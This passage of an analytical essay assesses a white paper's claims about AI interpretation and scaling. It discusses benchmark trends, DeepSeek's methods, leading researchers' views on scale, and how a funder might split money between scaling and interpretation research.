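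It was wrong as a forecast for AI in general. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

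These gains don't show that scale alone works, though. Between those dates, developers changed the training text, the post-training, the length of the models' reasoning and the software around the models, and they seldom publish enough to separate the effects. ARC-AGI-2 also suits training with checkable rewards, since a program can compare a grid with the right answer. The scores are evidence that current methods of building AI systems, taken together, haven't plateaued, but they don't show how much of the progress would have come from a larger pretraining run alone, or from longer reasoning without better training.

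ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also do not measure interpretation. Each puzzle has a correct output, so noticing a second possible rule improves the score only if it leads to that output. Skill at finding a rule from a few examples may help with reading a text, but nobody seems to have measured how closely scores on such puzzles correlate with scores on tests of ambiguity.

The white paper could have made a narrower claim, that progress on interpretation has stalled while other abilities improve. The evidence for this is mixed. On yes-or-no implicatures, scores rose from near chance to near the human average within a few years. Recognition of ambiguity looks worse, since even GPT-5.4 usually missed some of a question's readings. But no one seems to have run the same test of plurality on each new generation of models, so it is unclear whether progress there has plateaued or continued steadily.

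The argument for interpretive technologies doesn't depend on a plateau. Even if general scores keep rising, developers without a good measure of interpretation can't tell whether their models are improving at it. The case for alternative architectures depends on a plateau much more, because fast progress with existing designs weakens the reason to replace them.

Different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, which lends some support to the charge of homogenisation, though much of that similarity comes from the answers being about the same topic. This doesn't show that a new architecture would help, because two very different networks trained to predict the same text might learn the same habits. In that case, more varied data would help more.

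### What DeepSeek shows

The white paper's most striking evidence concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and capable reasoning model. Hemment and colleagues say that DeepSeek achieved competitive performance "by integrating humanities scholars directly into technical development teams", and that this demonstrates the measurable value of their own approach, but again they give no source.

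There is evidence for part of this. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek hired people without a computing background to help its models with other subjects, including poetry and China's college entrance exam. These hires may well have improved the models' writing or their knowledge of Chinese culture.

DeepSeek's technical reports do not support the causal claim, because they attribute the results to other causes. The report on its V3 model credits a design that uses only part of the network for each token, a more compact way of storing the context, and lower-precision arithmetic. The report on R1, the reasoning model, credits reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers. Neither compares a model built with humanities scholars against one built without them. R1 is therefore a better example of gains from checkable rewards than of gains from the humanities,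 and the white paper's case is stronger without it.

### What prominent researchers expect from scaling

Several well-known researchers have also expressed doubts about scale since 2025, but for reasons mostly unrelated to interpretation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped establish the scaling approach, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do.

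Rich Sutton gave Patel an interview two months earlier. Although supporters of language models often quote his "Bitter Lesson", he said that these models are "about mimicking people" and not about figuring out what to do. He wants systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. For interpretation, however, imitating people may be less of a drawback. A program can win at Go while ignoring how people play, but understanding how readers take a sentence requires learning about readers. It's also hard to see what consequence would teach Sutton's kind of learner that it had misread a short story.

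Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines should learn to predict events from richer data such as video. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Learning from richer data might help a model understand what happens to a door left open all afternoon, but it's less clear how it would help with the manager's hint about a job.

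In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. The survey predates the gains on ARC-AGI-2, so some respondents may have changed their minds. General intelligence also requires much more than interpretation does, so a respondent could consistently believe that scaling will produce excellent readers of fiction but never general intelligence.

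Others see no sign of a limit. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and post-training and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2026 interview with Patel that he still held the view he wrote down in 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs. His list includes computing power and the quantity of data, but also the data's quality and breadth and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. Those last items are close to the work proposed in the white paper. Part of the public disagreement is about whether choosing data and objectives counts as scaling or as research.

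### The strongest case for scale

The best argument for relying on scale to improve interpretation is that similar doubts have proved wrong before. Bar-Hillel thought no program would ever work out that "pen" meant a playpen, and the designers of the Winograd schemas thought text statistics wouldn't resolve their pronouns. Early tests of implicature seemed to show that pretrained models needed special tuning, but newer pretrained models did well without it. Each time, there was a plausible reason to think that learning from text wouldn't be enough. Anyone who now says that plurality is different has to explain why their reason is better than the earlier ones.

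The training task itself is also a positive reason to expect progress, because text comes from people who want something, and a model that works out what they want will predict their words better. In 2023, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the culprit's name, which a model can predict well only by following the clues. The same applies to hints. When Juan answers Esther's invitation by saying that he has to work, a model that understands he is refusing can predict that she'll sound disappointed. Some texts give several interpretations, as in literary criticism, court rulings with a dissent, and arguments between friends about what a message meant. Predicting these well requires giving some probability to each reading. Such passages are rare, but a model that already knows the common patterns has mostly rare ones left to learn.

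Finally, most of the discouraging tests used models behind the frontier. The best-known result on ambiguity comes from GPT-4 in 2023, the close-reading scores stop in early 2025, and only small models wrote Dixit clues. Some failures also shrink when the prompt asks for the right behaviour, as when Claude Sonnet 4 was told that asking questions was critical. In such cases, the model may already have the ability and need only a little post-training to use it.

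This is a serious case, but it has gaps. Researchers knew that the earlier barriers had fallen because all of them had an answer key. If models had become good at plurality last year, few existing tests would have detected it, and the record can't include failures on tests that nobody has built. The argument about older models is also weaker than it was, because the LALA benchmark included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the strongest models had trouble with ambiguity. Results from an old model leave a new model's performance unknown, which is a reason to rerun the test rather than to expect success.

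The point about prompts also weakens the case for scale alone, because if a large model has the ability but doesn't show it, somebody must decide that several readings are worth showing and then train for it. The most defensible position for a supporter of scale is probably that large general models supply most of the ability and a modest amount of deliberate work gets them to use it.

### Paying for both

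A funder doesn't have to choose between scale and other research directions. Hemment and colleagues put the cost of developing a model in the billions of pounds, so even a five-year programme costing £20 million would come to at most 2% of that. Cancelling it would buy almost no extra scale. AI companies will pay for scale anyway, because it improves products they can sell. They have less reason to pay for a test of how village and city readers understand a short story.

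Whether to spend £20 million on the research depends on how likely it is to make a difference. Suppose there's an 80% chance that ordinary scaling will produce good interpreters within the period, and a one-in-four chance that the research succeeds if scaling fails. The research then makes a difference 5% of the time, so it is worth funding if better interpretation is worth more than £400 million. That doesn't seem extravagant for products with hundreds of millions of users. A sceptic would reply that one in four is too generous for an agenda that hasn't yet produced a working system. At one in forty, the benefit would have to be more than £4 billion.

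Of the work proposed under the three directions, the evidence is strongest for designing data and rewards around interpretation, a part of interpretive technologies. IntentRL taught a small model to cover several readings of a question, and training with simulated users made models better at asking for clarification. These projects used standard transformers, so they aren't evidence that a new architecture is necessary. Ensembles have some indirect support from the experiments in which agents did far better once a user answered their questions.

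Tests are a safer investment than trained models. A funder who paid for RoBERTa's pronoun data in 2019 to get a better pronoun solver would have gained a lead of about a year before GPT-3 did nearly as well without the data. WinoGrande, the test built from the same data, was still used to evaluate GPT-4 in 2023, despite its faults. A good test of plurality would be useful to both sides because it could show either that scale is enough or that it isn't.

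One argument for involving the humanities doesn't depend on any of this. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Shah (2026), chief executive of the British Academy, writes that technologies deliver value only if people think about how they fit into human systems. He mentions public fear of AI and the backlash against genetically modified food in 1990s Britain. His argument is a good reason to study how hospitals and councils use AI. But it would hold even if models already interpreted texts perfectly, so it can't justify a budget for improving their interpretation.

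Some objections to funding interpretation research are ethical rather than about value for money. Klein and colleagues warn against computer science extracting what it wants from humanities research, which could happen if scholars end up supplying labels for other people's models. The risk of manipulation is harder to avoid, since a model that can predict how a particular community will take a phrase can be used to exploit that community. But a model that learned the same skill through scale would be just as dangerous, and without tests of interpretation, its developers might not know it had the skill.

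The order of spending therefore matters more than the total. A funder could first pay for one or two tests like the one with the village and city readers, and run them on several sizes of the same model and on each new frontier release. If the larger models forecast both groups well without special training, the money for training methods could go elsewhere. If the models kept making the same forecast for every group while their general scores rose, the case for designing data and rewards around interpretation would be much stronger.
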